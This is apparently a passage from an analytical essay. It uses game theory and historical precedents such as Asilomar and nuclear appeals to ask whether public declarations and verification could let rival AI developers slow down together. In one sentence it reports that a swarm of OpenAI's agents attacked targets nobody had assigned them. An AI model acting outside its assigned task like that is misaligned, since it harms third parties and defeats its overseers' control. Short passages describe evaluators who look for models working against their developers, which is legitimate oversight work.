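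As with the loudspeaker figures, if A is 90% sure that each of four rivals will slow, and their choices are independent, the chance that all four slow is only about 66%. A then expects 2.62 from slowing and 2.66 from racing, so it races. It would need to be 90.4% sure of each rival to choose slowing.

Rivals are unlikely to all slow down mainly because their decisions are independent, and a public event can make them less so. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the whole industry takes a joint warning or a frightening accident seriously. Each rival slows with probability 97% if that happens and 27% if it doesn't. Each rival's overall probability of slowing is still 90%, since 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.9.

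| | Independent choices | One public event |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given rival slows | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that all four slow | 66% | 80% |
| A's average from slowing | 2.62 | 3.19 |
| A's average from racing | 2.66 | 2.80 |

A now slows, even though it trusts each rival no more than before, because its rivals tend to slow or race together. It can do better still by waiting to see how the industry responds to the news. If the news has clearly had an effect, the chance that all four slow is 89%, and if it clearly hasn't, A can race with the others and avoid being left behind.

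The endorsements of 12 September came so close together that they can hardly have been independent. We would expect this if one public event could influence several companies at once, although the endorsements were statements rather than decisions about training runs.

Moving together helps only when a slowdown needs nearly all of the rivals. If any three of A's four rivals were enough, a slowdown would happen 95% of the time when they chose independently but only 90% of the time with the public event, because if the event failed, none of them would slow down. In practice, a small developer far behind the frontier might not matter much, though in one of the situations that Roussel and colleagues describe, the developer that is behind has the strongest reason to keep racing.

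### When knowing more about rivals adds to the danger

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that a race can become more dangerous when the teams know more about one another. In their model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a lower safety level helps a team win. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e is the enmity between teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

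Take two bitter rivals, with e = 1 and µ = 2.

| What the teams know about capabilities | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% |
| Both teams' | 42% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's gains little by cutting safety slightly. It becomes a bit more likely to win but adds risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, and with these numbers the two effects balance only at full safety. A team that knows only its own capability has a reason to take risks if that capability is low. When both capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety just enough to stop the second team from overtaking it. With these rivals, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so a lead of 0.25 means a 75% chance of disaster.

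Having no information is always safest in the model, but whether private or public information is riskier depends on the circumstances. For milder rivals in a race where corner-cutting matters more (e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5), the risk is 50% with no information, 78% with private information and 67% with public information.

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, trace the result to the extreme assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees a win. When they allow for luck, which also matters in real races, public information still makes close rivals more reckless, but teams that discover they are far apart compete less. In moderately uncertain races, public information is often safer than private information. Fudenberg and Koh also favour openness, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a bigger lead before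 its rival reacts.

In all these models, the information is about capabilities, while a declaration is mostly about concern. Learning that a rival is worried doesn't tell a developer how close the race is. But a declaration can also reveal something about capabilities. *Pacing the Frontier* says the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", which is information about their progress as well as a reason for concern.

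### How a declaration can backfire

Publicity can make a joint slowdown possible, but it can also prevent one. Suppose each of the five developers privately gives each rival a 92% chance of slowing. The chance that all four rivals slow is then 72%, so everyone slows. Now suppose an organiser publishes a demanding declaration with four signatures, and the fifth developer announces that it will never slow down. The other four can each see that a full slowdown is impossible, and that the others see it too, so they all race. If nobody had asked in public, they might only have suspected privately that the fifth would refuse, which is another reason to sound out the most important potential signatories first.

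Even a list without refusals can discourage people. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* stressed the pressure on every company not to slow alone. In the two-developer game, A slows only if it expects B to slow without first seeing what A does. Hundreds of B's employees have now told A that B is under pressure not to do that, which gives A a reason to doubt that B will.

A declaration can also make a developer more afraid of disaster but less willing to slow down, if it makes a lone lead look more valuable. Suppose a warning about superintelligence persuades a developer that the chance of disaster is 25% rather than 20%, but also that a lone lead is worth 7 rather than 5. In the earlier table of stakes, the average payoff from racing alone rises from 3 to 4, and slowing is now as good as racing only if the developer is certain that its rival will slow too.

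Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described essentially this problem for governments in 2024. He argued that if Washington and Beijing take superintelligence seriously enough to worry about safety, they will also see that economic and military dominance is at stake, and that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) offers a partial answer, arguing that very fast development makes it more likely that no human group ends up in control, so the gain from racing ahead of rivals who have stopped is smaller than it looks. A declaration that made this point as well as naming the danger would be less likely to tempt anyone to race.

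Talking about a race can help to bring one about. Carlsmith warns that if people say "obviously our opponents will defect, so obviously we will too", they may turn out to be right. *AI race*, a reference page for the effective altruism community, makes a similar point about leaders who describe AI as winner-take-all, and adds that Armstrong and colleagues' finding could itself encourage secrecy and make trust harder to build. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that in such a race, officials who cannot bear to fall behind a rival might accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

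### Developers who think the risk is small

So far A and B have mostly agreed about the danger. Suppose instead that A puts the chance of disaster at 20%, B puts it at 5%, and the prize for a lone lead is 5. A is in an assurance game and would slow down if it were 62% sure that B would too. B estimates that a lone racer gets 4.5, more than the 4 from slowing together, so B will race whatever A does. If A knows B's estimate, A will race too.

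Making A's worry common knowledge changes nothing here, because B can still think A is wrong. B might even welcome the news, since a worried rival is more likely to slow down and leave B in front.

B would accept a binding agreement, because it prefers both developers slowing to both racing. Carlsmith points out that some actors would not. A developer that thinks the dangers of losing control are imaginary will race whatever its rivals do, and would rather everyone raced than everyone slowed, so it is in neither an assurance game nor a prisoner's dilemma. Many researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey preferred faster progress overall, but the chief executives who endorsed Amodei's essay in 2026 do not seem to.

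Publicity may help a little if A's worry prompts B to look at the evidence again. B's estimate of the risk would have to rise above 10% before B would join A in slowing down, and at 11% B would still want to be about 95% sure that A would slow down. Test results that B's own scientists could repeat would probably change B's estimate more than A's worry would.

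## What makes an agreement hold

Suppose the first three premises are true. A and B have read the same declaration, each believes the other is willing to slow down, and only doubt about the other had held them back. They announce a joint slowdown. Six months later B releases a model much better than A's engineers expected, and A has to decide whether B cheated or just had a good idea.

The declaration cannot help A with that. Two companies can have common knowledge of opinions (both boards think the race is dangerous), of intentions (both plan to slow if the other does) or of conduct (both are slowing). A signed text can make opinions common knowledge, and perhaps intentions too, if the wording is specific and the people who run the companies sign it. It can't make conduct common knowledge, because conduct comes after the signing and mostly happens in data centres that rivals can't enter.

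### The same choice every round

In the prisoner's dilemma, where a lone racer gets 5, A has no reason to slow if the developers choose only once. But developers choose repeatedly, and B can respond to what A did last time. Suppose they agree that each will slow until it sees the other race, and will then race for good. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a developer gives to a payoff that comes one round later. With δ at 0.8, a payoff of 4 in the next round counts as 3.2 today. If B notices cheating after one round, A's totals are:

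- keeping the agreement: 4 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 4/(1 − δ)
- cheating: 5 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that A should keep the agreement when 4 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + 2δ. The right-hand side is 5 − 3δ, so δ has to be at least 1/3.

Now suppose B needs three rounds to notice cheating. If A cheats, it gets 5 for three rounds and 2 in each round after that, so its total, multiplied by 1 − δ, is 5(1 − δ³) + 2δ³ = 5 − 3δ³. A keeps the agreement only if δ³ is at least 1/3, so δ must be at least about 0.69. The required δ is higher because A can cheat for longer before B responds, even though the payoffs in each round are the same.

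Fast monitoring also changes which game the developers are playing. The payoffs below assume that δ = 0.8, that cheating is detected after one round, and that each developer either honours the agreement or races from the start. They are averages per round, with later rounds counting for less.

| | B honours | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A honours | 4, 4 | 1.6, 2.6 |
| A races | 2.6, 1.6 | 2, 2 |

This is an assurance game, so each developer's confidence in the other matters again, but A needs much less confidence than in the one-off game.

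| Rounds before cheating shows | Lowest δ at which the agreement can hold | Confidence threshold at δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.58 | 44% |
| 3 | 0.69 | 65% |
| 6 | 0.83 | none |

At six rounds the prisoner's dilemma is back, and A races even if it is certain that B would honour the agreement.

Inspectors can also miss cheating. If they have a chance m of catching a cheat in each round, the agreement can hold when δ is at least 1/(1 + 2m). This threshold is 1/2 when they catch half the cheats and 2/3 when they catch a quarter. If there is a 5% chance of a false alarm in each round, an agreement with this unforgiving punishment would last only about 20 rounds on average, even between two honest companies.

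All of this assumes there will be a later round in which to punish cheating, so the discount factor δ has to include the chance that there won't be. If one round's head start had a 70% chance of settling the race, δ could be no higher than 0.3, and the agreement would fail even if cheating were detected within one round. This is the most serious doubt about applying the repeated game to AI, because the closer developers think they are to a decisive lead, the less the threat of retaliation deters them.

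### Promises that depend on other promises

Some people would promise to slow, or just sign a letter, if they knew that others would too. In the earlier example of ten researchers who each needed to see one other name, nobody signed. An organiser can solve this with conditional signatures:

1. Each researcher privately tells the organiser how many others must sign before her own name counts.
2. The organiser looks for the largest group in which everybody's condition is met.
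3. The organiser publishes all of those names at once, or none if there is no such group.

With the same method, all ten researchers' names appear, whereas the group's open list stopped at one. The method removes the fear of being exposed alone, as long as the researchers trust the organiser to keep their names private. But signing the text doesn't oblige them to do anything afterwards.

An assurance contract applies the same condition to action. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explains it with a town that needs a dike to hold back a river. Anyone who helps build it when too few others do wastes effort worth 100. If the dike holds, each person who helped gets 900, and anyone who stayed at home gets 950. So people may stay at home both because they fear wasting their effort and because they hope for a free ride.

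The mayor can announce that work will start only if enough people come to the town hall. No effort is wasted that way, but someone who stays at home while others build still gets 50 more. If the mayor requires everyone in town to agree, free riding is impossible too, because the dike won't be built if anyone is absent. But if walking to the town hall is even slightly inconvenient, people who expect others to stay at home will stay at home themselves. Tabarrok warns that "any failure of the common knowledge assumption" can prevent the good outcome.

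For A and B, imagine a binding contract to slow that takes effect only if both sign, with a signing cost of 0.1 for lawyers and management time. A gets 3.9 if it signs and B does too, 1.9 if it signs and B doesn't, and 2 if it refuses. Signing is better when

3.9p + 1.9(1 − p) > 2

or p > 5%, where p is now the chance that B signs. Without the contract, A needed to be two-thirds sure of B in the assurance game, and no degree of confidence was enough in the prisoner's dilemma. With five developers, and a contract that needs all of them, A would have to be about 47% sure of each rival, down from 90%.

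Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract removes even the 5%. If fewer than K people accept the contract, the organiser pays each of them a sum F. If K or more accept, each of them pays S and the organiser provides something worth V to each member of the group. When K is the whole group and V is more than S, accepting is best whatever the others do. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives an example in which someone pledges $80 towards a project worth $100 to him. He gains $20 if enough others pledge, and gets his money back with a bonus if they don't. In the developers' case, a bonus of 0.2 would raise the payoff from signing alone to 2.1, just above the 2 from refusing.

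An experiment by Cason and Zubrickas found that such bonuses increase the provision of public goods. But *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)* says that "no one is using them", and a good reason for caution is that the organiser needs to know roughly what the project is worth to each person. In one of Tabarrok's examples, where people's valuations are private and vary widely, the most profitable contract succeeds only about half the time. The post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* adds that these contracts can't raise much money when it is hard to find many people who value the project above some minimum.

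Among AI developers, a contract that needs every company to sign gives each one a veto, while one that needs only four out of five leaves the fifth free to race ahead. The bonus would also make a signature unreliable as evidence, since a company could sign just because it expected a rival to refuse. Most importantly, these contracts get people to sign but assume that a court or someone else will enforce the agreement. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expected to slow or pause if other frontier developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". Checking that condition requires inspecting the other developers, whereas anyone can check signatures by reading a list.

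### Inspectors, chips and reports

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes embedding outside evaluators in each company, with ongoing access like an employee's, and calls this the key step for making pacing commitments verifiable. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Evaluators have usually tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do serious harm inside the company long before then, and that much depends on procedures outsiders never see.

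Six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, are now working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The first results show both the value of the arrangement and its main weakness. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which is close to what a pacing agreement would need to measure. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

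So a rival has to rely on METR's word for much of this, which may be enough. If A and B both trust METR, and each knows that the other does, a published finding can make B's conduct close to common knowledge without revealing B's secrets. METR also had the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know where evidence is missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and an accusation of cheating based on such evidence would be hard to settle.

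OpenAI has gone less far. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged. Apollo's team of six has four months. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo will look for signs that models are working against their developers, and METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A rival would ask different questions, and Anthropic would not learn from either assignment whether OpenAI is slowing down.

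Monitoring compute, the processing power used for AI, might answer that question more directly. Training a frontier model uses a huge number of specialised chips for weeks or months, so inspectors could in principle count the chips, meter their electricity or read secure logs of their use. Far less has been done on this than on embedded evaluators. The employees of leading companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July thought the world still lacked the technical tools for pacing. Companies also closely guard the necessary information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the things the company can't share publicly. Even perfect metering would miss better algorithms, which let a developer progress faster on the same chips, and inspectors would still have to distinguish training from serving customers.

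Companies could also report on themselves. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a proposal by Anthropic that would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. A rating and assignment system would stop them from choosing a lenient evaluator, and false statements would carry civil penalties. Nobody knows how honest the reports would be, since this is still a proposal. Reports every six months also look too infrequent for pacing. If a round in the developers' game lasts two months, a company that cheats just after one report has three rounds before the next, which raises the confidence threshold from 22% to 65%.

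### When rivals agree to make less

American law makes it risky for competitors to put any of this in a contract, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning that the court won't consider any justification. The standard example is a deal between rivals to limit output, which is the form a joint pause would take.

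Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside any transaction. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years testing this in court, when private plaintiffs can win three times their losses.

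The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett describe four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

| Version | Antitrust position |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Developers agree with one another to pause | May be illegal per se |
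| Each developer contracts separately with one auditor | Easier to defend, though one firm's failed test still halts another's work |
| A law requires the pause | Little risk, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

In the repeated game, an agreement needs commitment, notification, verification and penalties for cheating. Felstead points out that a plaintiff would use these same features to prove that an agreement exists. The versions that companies can safely adopt on their own are therefore the least likely to hold.

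Even public statements can serve as that proof. On 18 September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on executives' public remarks and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs also treat Amodei's remark that some safety conversations would need a legal waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. The complaint contains only allegations and may fail, but it counts against the organisers' argument, because the more clearly rivals show each other in public that they intend to slow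 down, the more they appear to have an agreement.

Lawyers disagree about what to do. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked for explicit safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the talk of a waiver suggests. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse", and the Trump administration dismissed it as "moat-digging".

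A panel of antitrust experts considered the question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption but saw a use for guidance, such as business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One respondent pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another, citing the engineers' case, thought agencies should not weigh safety against competition at all.

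Much of this disagreement shrinks once we separate joint testing from joint agreements to slow development. The Mercatus Center would ask whether a collaboration restricts output or suppresses innovation. Sharing test methods does neither, whereas a pacing agreement limits development on purpose. Still, legal uncertainty seems to discourage even joint testing. When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they tested only models that were already public. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a suggestion that antitrust worries may keep unreleased systems out of such work.

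Federal guidance would help, but state attorneys general and customers can sue regardless of what federal agencies decide. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and began consulting on new ones in February 2026, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026).

### Asking for the tools

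A law could solve several of these problems at once by putting inspectors in every American developer, punishing cheating and removing most of the antitrust risk. Companies can't arrange all of that among themselves, but they can ask for such a law together. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine in American law, competitors may jointly petition the government even for laws that would restrict competition between them.

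This is the best argument for a declaration like *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked for tools rather than a slowdown. A legislator who sees more than a thousand names from rival companies has some reason to think the industry would accept inspection. If the tools became available, modest trust might be enough. With one-round detection, A needs to be only 22% sure of B, and a declaration could more plausibly produce that much confidence than two-thirds.

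There is some sign of this. Amodei borrowed the statement's name for his plan in September, and in November he outlined a law that would include embedded evaluators and limits on speed. But he gave two other reasons for changing his mind: AI had progressed faster since the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had assigned them. The declaration may have given him a name for the plan and a friendlier audience, but he might well have proposed the plan anyway.

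An American law would also leave out developers in China. Amodei wants governments to coordinate with Beijing but warns that compliance would be hard to verify. The White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, through which each side could learn about the other's accidents but not about its training runs.

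## Scientific declarations on other dangerous technologies

Scientists were calling for restraint over dangerous technologies long before the 2023 pause letter, and we now know how some of those appeals turned out. As with the two developers, it mattered whether anyone would gain by going ahead anyway, and whether others would notice.

| Appeal | Who had to hold back | Public at the time? | Reward for going ahead | Could a breach stay hidden? |
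|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard petition, 1945 | The US president | No | A quick end to the war, as officials saw it | No |
| Russell-Einstein Manifesto, 1955 | Governments with nuclear weapons | Yes | Military advantage | Partly |
| Berg letter, 1974 | Molecular biologists | Yes | A published discovery | Only if unpublished |
| Germline editing statement, 2015 | Geneticists and fertility clinics | Yes | Fame, and perhaps a market | For a while |
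| Mirror life warning, 2024 | Synthetic biologists | Yes | A scientific first | For a while |

### Eleven biologists ask for a pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He also planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted his colleagues and postponed putting the hybrid into *E. coli*.

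Two years later Herbert Boyer told a conference about a method that made it easy to join DNA from very different organisms. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to "join with the members of this committee in voluntarily deferring" two types of experiment:

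1. Giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, if such strains did not already exist.
2. Linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as the small rings of DNA in bacteria.

The signatories advised biologists only to think carefully before joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA. David Baltimore, one of the signatories, later explained in an interview quoted in *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) that the arguments about those experiments were vaguer, and that a strong request would have made the whole letter harder to accept. So the organisers softened their text to win support, as the organisers of *Pacing the Frontier* did. But a biologist could still check whether a planned experiment was one of the two types listed. The signatories also called for an international meeting early in 1975, so nobody had to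 wait indefinitely.

The signatures were informative because the signers were giving something up. Boyer and his collaborator Stanley Cohen, who had just shown how well the method worked, both signed. Within a month, Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page reply, promising to stop experiments of the first type that he was already doing. A reply like that from B would give A much better evidence about what B was going to do.

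Berg and the biologist Maxine Singer (1995) recalled "widespread consternation" about the restrictions but maintained that everyone observed them. Both had helped organise the effort and nobody inspected the laboratories, so their account does not prove that no one cheated in private. But biologists had little to gain from experiments they could never publish.

### Why the biologists waited

Fredrickson points out that a scientist who wants credit for a discovery has to report it fully and let others check it, so seeking credit exposes a breach. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a developer that races alone gets 5. Suppose that exposure would reduce that payoff by 4, through lost funding and reputation, and that it happens with probability v. The lone racer then averages 5 − 4v, and the confidence threshold becomes 2/(1 + 4v).

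| Chance that a breach comes out | Lone racer's average | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | none |
| 25% | 4 | 100% |
| 50% | 3 | 67% |
| 100% | 1 | 40% |

Someone who meant to publish had a close to 100% chance of being caught. That only deters people if colleagues are ready to punish the offender, and in 1974 they probably were.

The field was also small. Berg invited about 150 people to the meeting that followed, including much of the field's elite. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that a voluntary consensus would be harder to reach today because competition and commercial pressure are greater.

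Funders also had great power. Baltimore told Grace that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied upward of 90% of the research money at the time. But the NIH made safety rules a condition of its grants only after the meeting, so its power is a better explanation for why biologists followed those rules than for why they paused their work beforehand. Still, few biologists probably wanted to annoy the agency during the pause.

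### The meeting at Asilomar

The biologists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Alexander Capron, a law professor who spoke there, told Michigan Public (2025) that worry about the dangers had led to the meeting, but that the scientists were mainly excited about the research they were going to do. On the second day, James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for an end to the moratorium. According to one reporter, Singer immediately stood up and asked him what had changed in six months.

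On the last morning, the participants agreed overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards but to rule out some experiments. Four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against the final statement. The next day, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

The vote may overstate how much the participants agreed. Grace reports a claim, based on accounts by Cohen and Boyer, that the atmosphere was so unpleasant that people were afraid to vote honestly. That would be preference falsification, this time in favour of caution. Many participants also wanted to keep outside regulators away, and the evening before the vote a lawyer had frightened them with a talk about who would be liable if anyone got hurt.

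The first well-known breach, in 1977, was of the NIH's rules rather than the original pause. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* describes how researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene in a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. Cook-Deegan considers the breach inadvertent. After discovering the mistake, the researchers destroyed the bacteria, repeated the work with a certified carrier and announced their success in May without mentioning the breach. But scientists in the field noticed how quickly they had finished. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that a Harvard group was taking considerably longer over similar experiments.

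The organisers of Asilomar deliberately left military uses off the agenda. At the end of the meeting, a Soviet delegate told the others that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. After the Soviet Union fell, it emerged that its scientists had used recombinant DNA to engineer biological weapons. That does not show that anyone broke the 1974 pause, but the people who reported that everybody had kept it could not have seen inside a weapons programme, which had no need to publish its work.

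### Two appeals about nuclear weapons

Time's *DOOMSDAY* cites a 1939 precedent for Berg's appeal, when a few physicists, including Leo Szilard, a Hungarian working in New York, asked their colleagues not to publish atomic data that Germany could use. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published its results, and the physicists in New York then published theirs. One refusal was enough to defeat the appeal, because there was little point in withholding data that another group had already published.

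By July 1945 Szilard was working in Chicago for the Manhattan Project, which had just built the atomic bomb. He and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use it against Japan unless the surrender terms had been made public in detail and Japan had refused them. The petition went through military channels, and Truman seems not to have seen it before the bombing of Hiroshima three weeks later. The government kept it secret for more than a decade.

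Many scientists in Chicago shared Szilard's view. When the laboratory polled 150 of its scientists that month, only 15% wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective, and most of the others preferred some kind of demonstration first. But Robert Oppenheimer stopped the petition from circulating at Los Alamos, where the project designed and built the bombs, so scientists at the two sites could not find out how much they agreed.

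Even with hindsight, I doubt we can safely conclude that publicity would have made the difference, because the scientists had already done their part and had nothing left to withhold. The decision belonged to officials who expected the bomb to shorten the war.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell made his appeal public on 9 July 1955, when he presented reporters in London with a manifesto that he, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists and scholars had signed. Einstein signed shortly before he died. Another signatory, Joliot-Curie, was a Communist, which made the text harder to dismiss as Western propaganda. The signatories reported that among experts "the men who know most are the most gloomy", and asked governments to admit publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes.

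The Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955 argued that a promise to give up hydrogen bombs would not be enough, because if war broke out, both sides would start making them again for fear that the other would do so alone and win. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and knowing that the other side is equally pessimistic doesn't change it. The American stockpile grew from about 2,400 warheads in 1955 to more than 31,000 in 1967.

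The signatories had also called for scientists to meet, and in 1957 twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, gathered in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The Pugwash conferences have continued since. Historians generally credit the manifesto with starting the conferences, but give the conferences more credit than the manifesto for later arms control. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that such contacts helped persuade Soviet leaders to accept limits on nuclear tests and missile defences.

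In 1962, American and Soviet scientists at Pugwash suggested sealed, automatic earthquake detectors as a way to check a test ban with fewer foreign inspectors. The 1963 treaty allowed underground tests, so it did not need the detectors. Leaders also had other reasons to sign it, including the Cuban missile crisis and public alarm about fallout, so the scientists' influence is hard to measure. Much of whatever influence they had came from closed meetings, where people from both sides could discuss technical details over many years without having to defend every remark in public.

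### Editing human embryos

In the spring of 2015 a Chinese team reported using CRISPR, a precise and fairly easy tool for changing DNA, on human embryos that could not have developed into babies. *Emerging ethical perspectives in the clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats* recounts that an American group, which knew the paper was coming, called for a moratorium on using CRISPR to make changes that children would inherit. The group included Berg and Baltimore, and it deliberately echoed the call of 1974.

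That December the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with clinical use until scientists had resolved the questions about safety and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. Nobody had the job of deciding when society had reached a consensus, so the consensus condition was much harder to apply than Berg's list of experiments.

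Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, argued that Asilomar worked because of a two-step containment strategy that would not carry over to human embryos. A laboratory can contain altered bacteria while it studies them, but an edited child lives outside the laboratory and may pass the changes on to her own children.

In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known or suspected what he was planning, and some had advised him against it, but none had raised the alarm in public. Although the norm was widely known, knowledge of the breach stayed scattered and private. Baltimore, who chaired the summit, called this "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community".

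He Jiankui announced his work himself and seems to have expected admiration. In the table above, exposure restrains a developer only if the developer expects to be harmed by it. The summit's organisers condemned what he had done as irresponsible, and at the end of 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, so anyone tempted to copy him now has a better idea of the consequences. But even after his announcement, the organisers wrote that it was time to define a path towards clinical trials, whereas eighteen scientists, again including Berg, called in March 2019 for a global moratorium of fixed length.

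Commercial interest has grown since then. In June 2026 researchers reported editing human embryos at the single-cell stage, and *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) described other scientists' alarm. For *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, Stein (2026) visited Origin Genomics, a New York company that hopes to repair disease-causing genes in embryos. This laboratory work doesn't break the 2015 statement, which was about clinical use. But if the company proves that embryo editing is safe, it will have met the statement's safety condition, leaving only the vague condition about consensus.

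### Giving up on mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Known life uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms, and the immune defences of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it.

According to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, 38 scientists warned of the danger of mirror organisms in December 2024. They recommended that nobody create them without strong evidence that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. One of the 38, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, gave up her own work towards a mirror cell, much as the biologists of 1974 gave up research they might otherwise have done.

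The incentives to hold back were unusually strong. Chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living mirror cell, and anyone who built a mirror bacterium would be among the first people exposed to it. A scientist who accepts the warning therefore has good reason not to build one even if she expects a rival to, so the declaration works mainly by persuading people of the danger.

In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" on this, but finds that preventing mirror life is harder than one might think. Mirror molecules could lead to better medicines, but research on them also brings a mirror cell closer, so scientists have to decide where to stop. In Barrett and Dannenberg's climate experiments, similar uncertainty about where the danger began was enough to break up cooperation.

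In June, Cara (2026) reported in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that some scientists are now pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions. In November, Glickstein (2026) still described the policy discussions as emerging in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, and estimated that scientists might be able to create mirror life in ten to 30 years. Nobody has yet been able to break the norm against creating mirror life, so its real test will come when a laboratory is a year or two away from succeeding.

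### The appeals that people remember

Asilomar is famous partly because it went well. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, calls the meeting "near-mythic" and thinks its example of scientists governing themselves has led to distrust. Far fewer people remember that Joliot-Curie refused Szilard's 1939 request to withhold fission research from publication.

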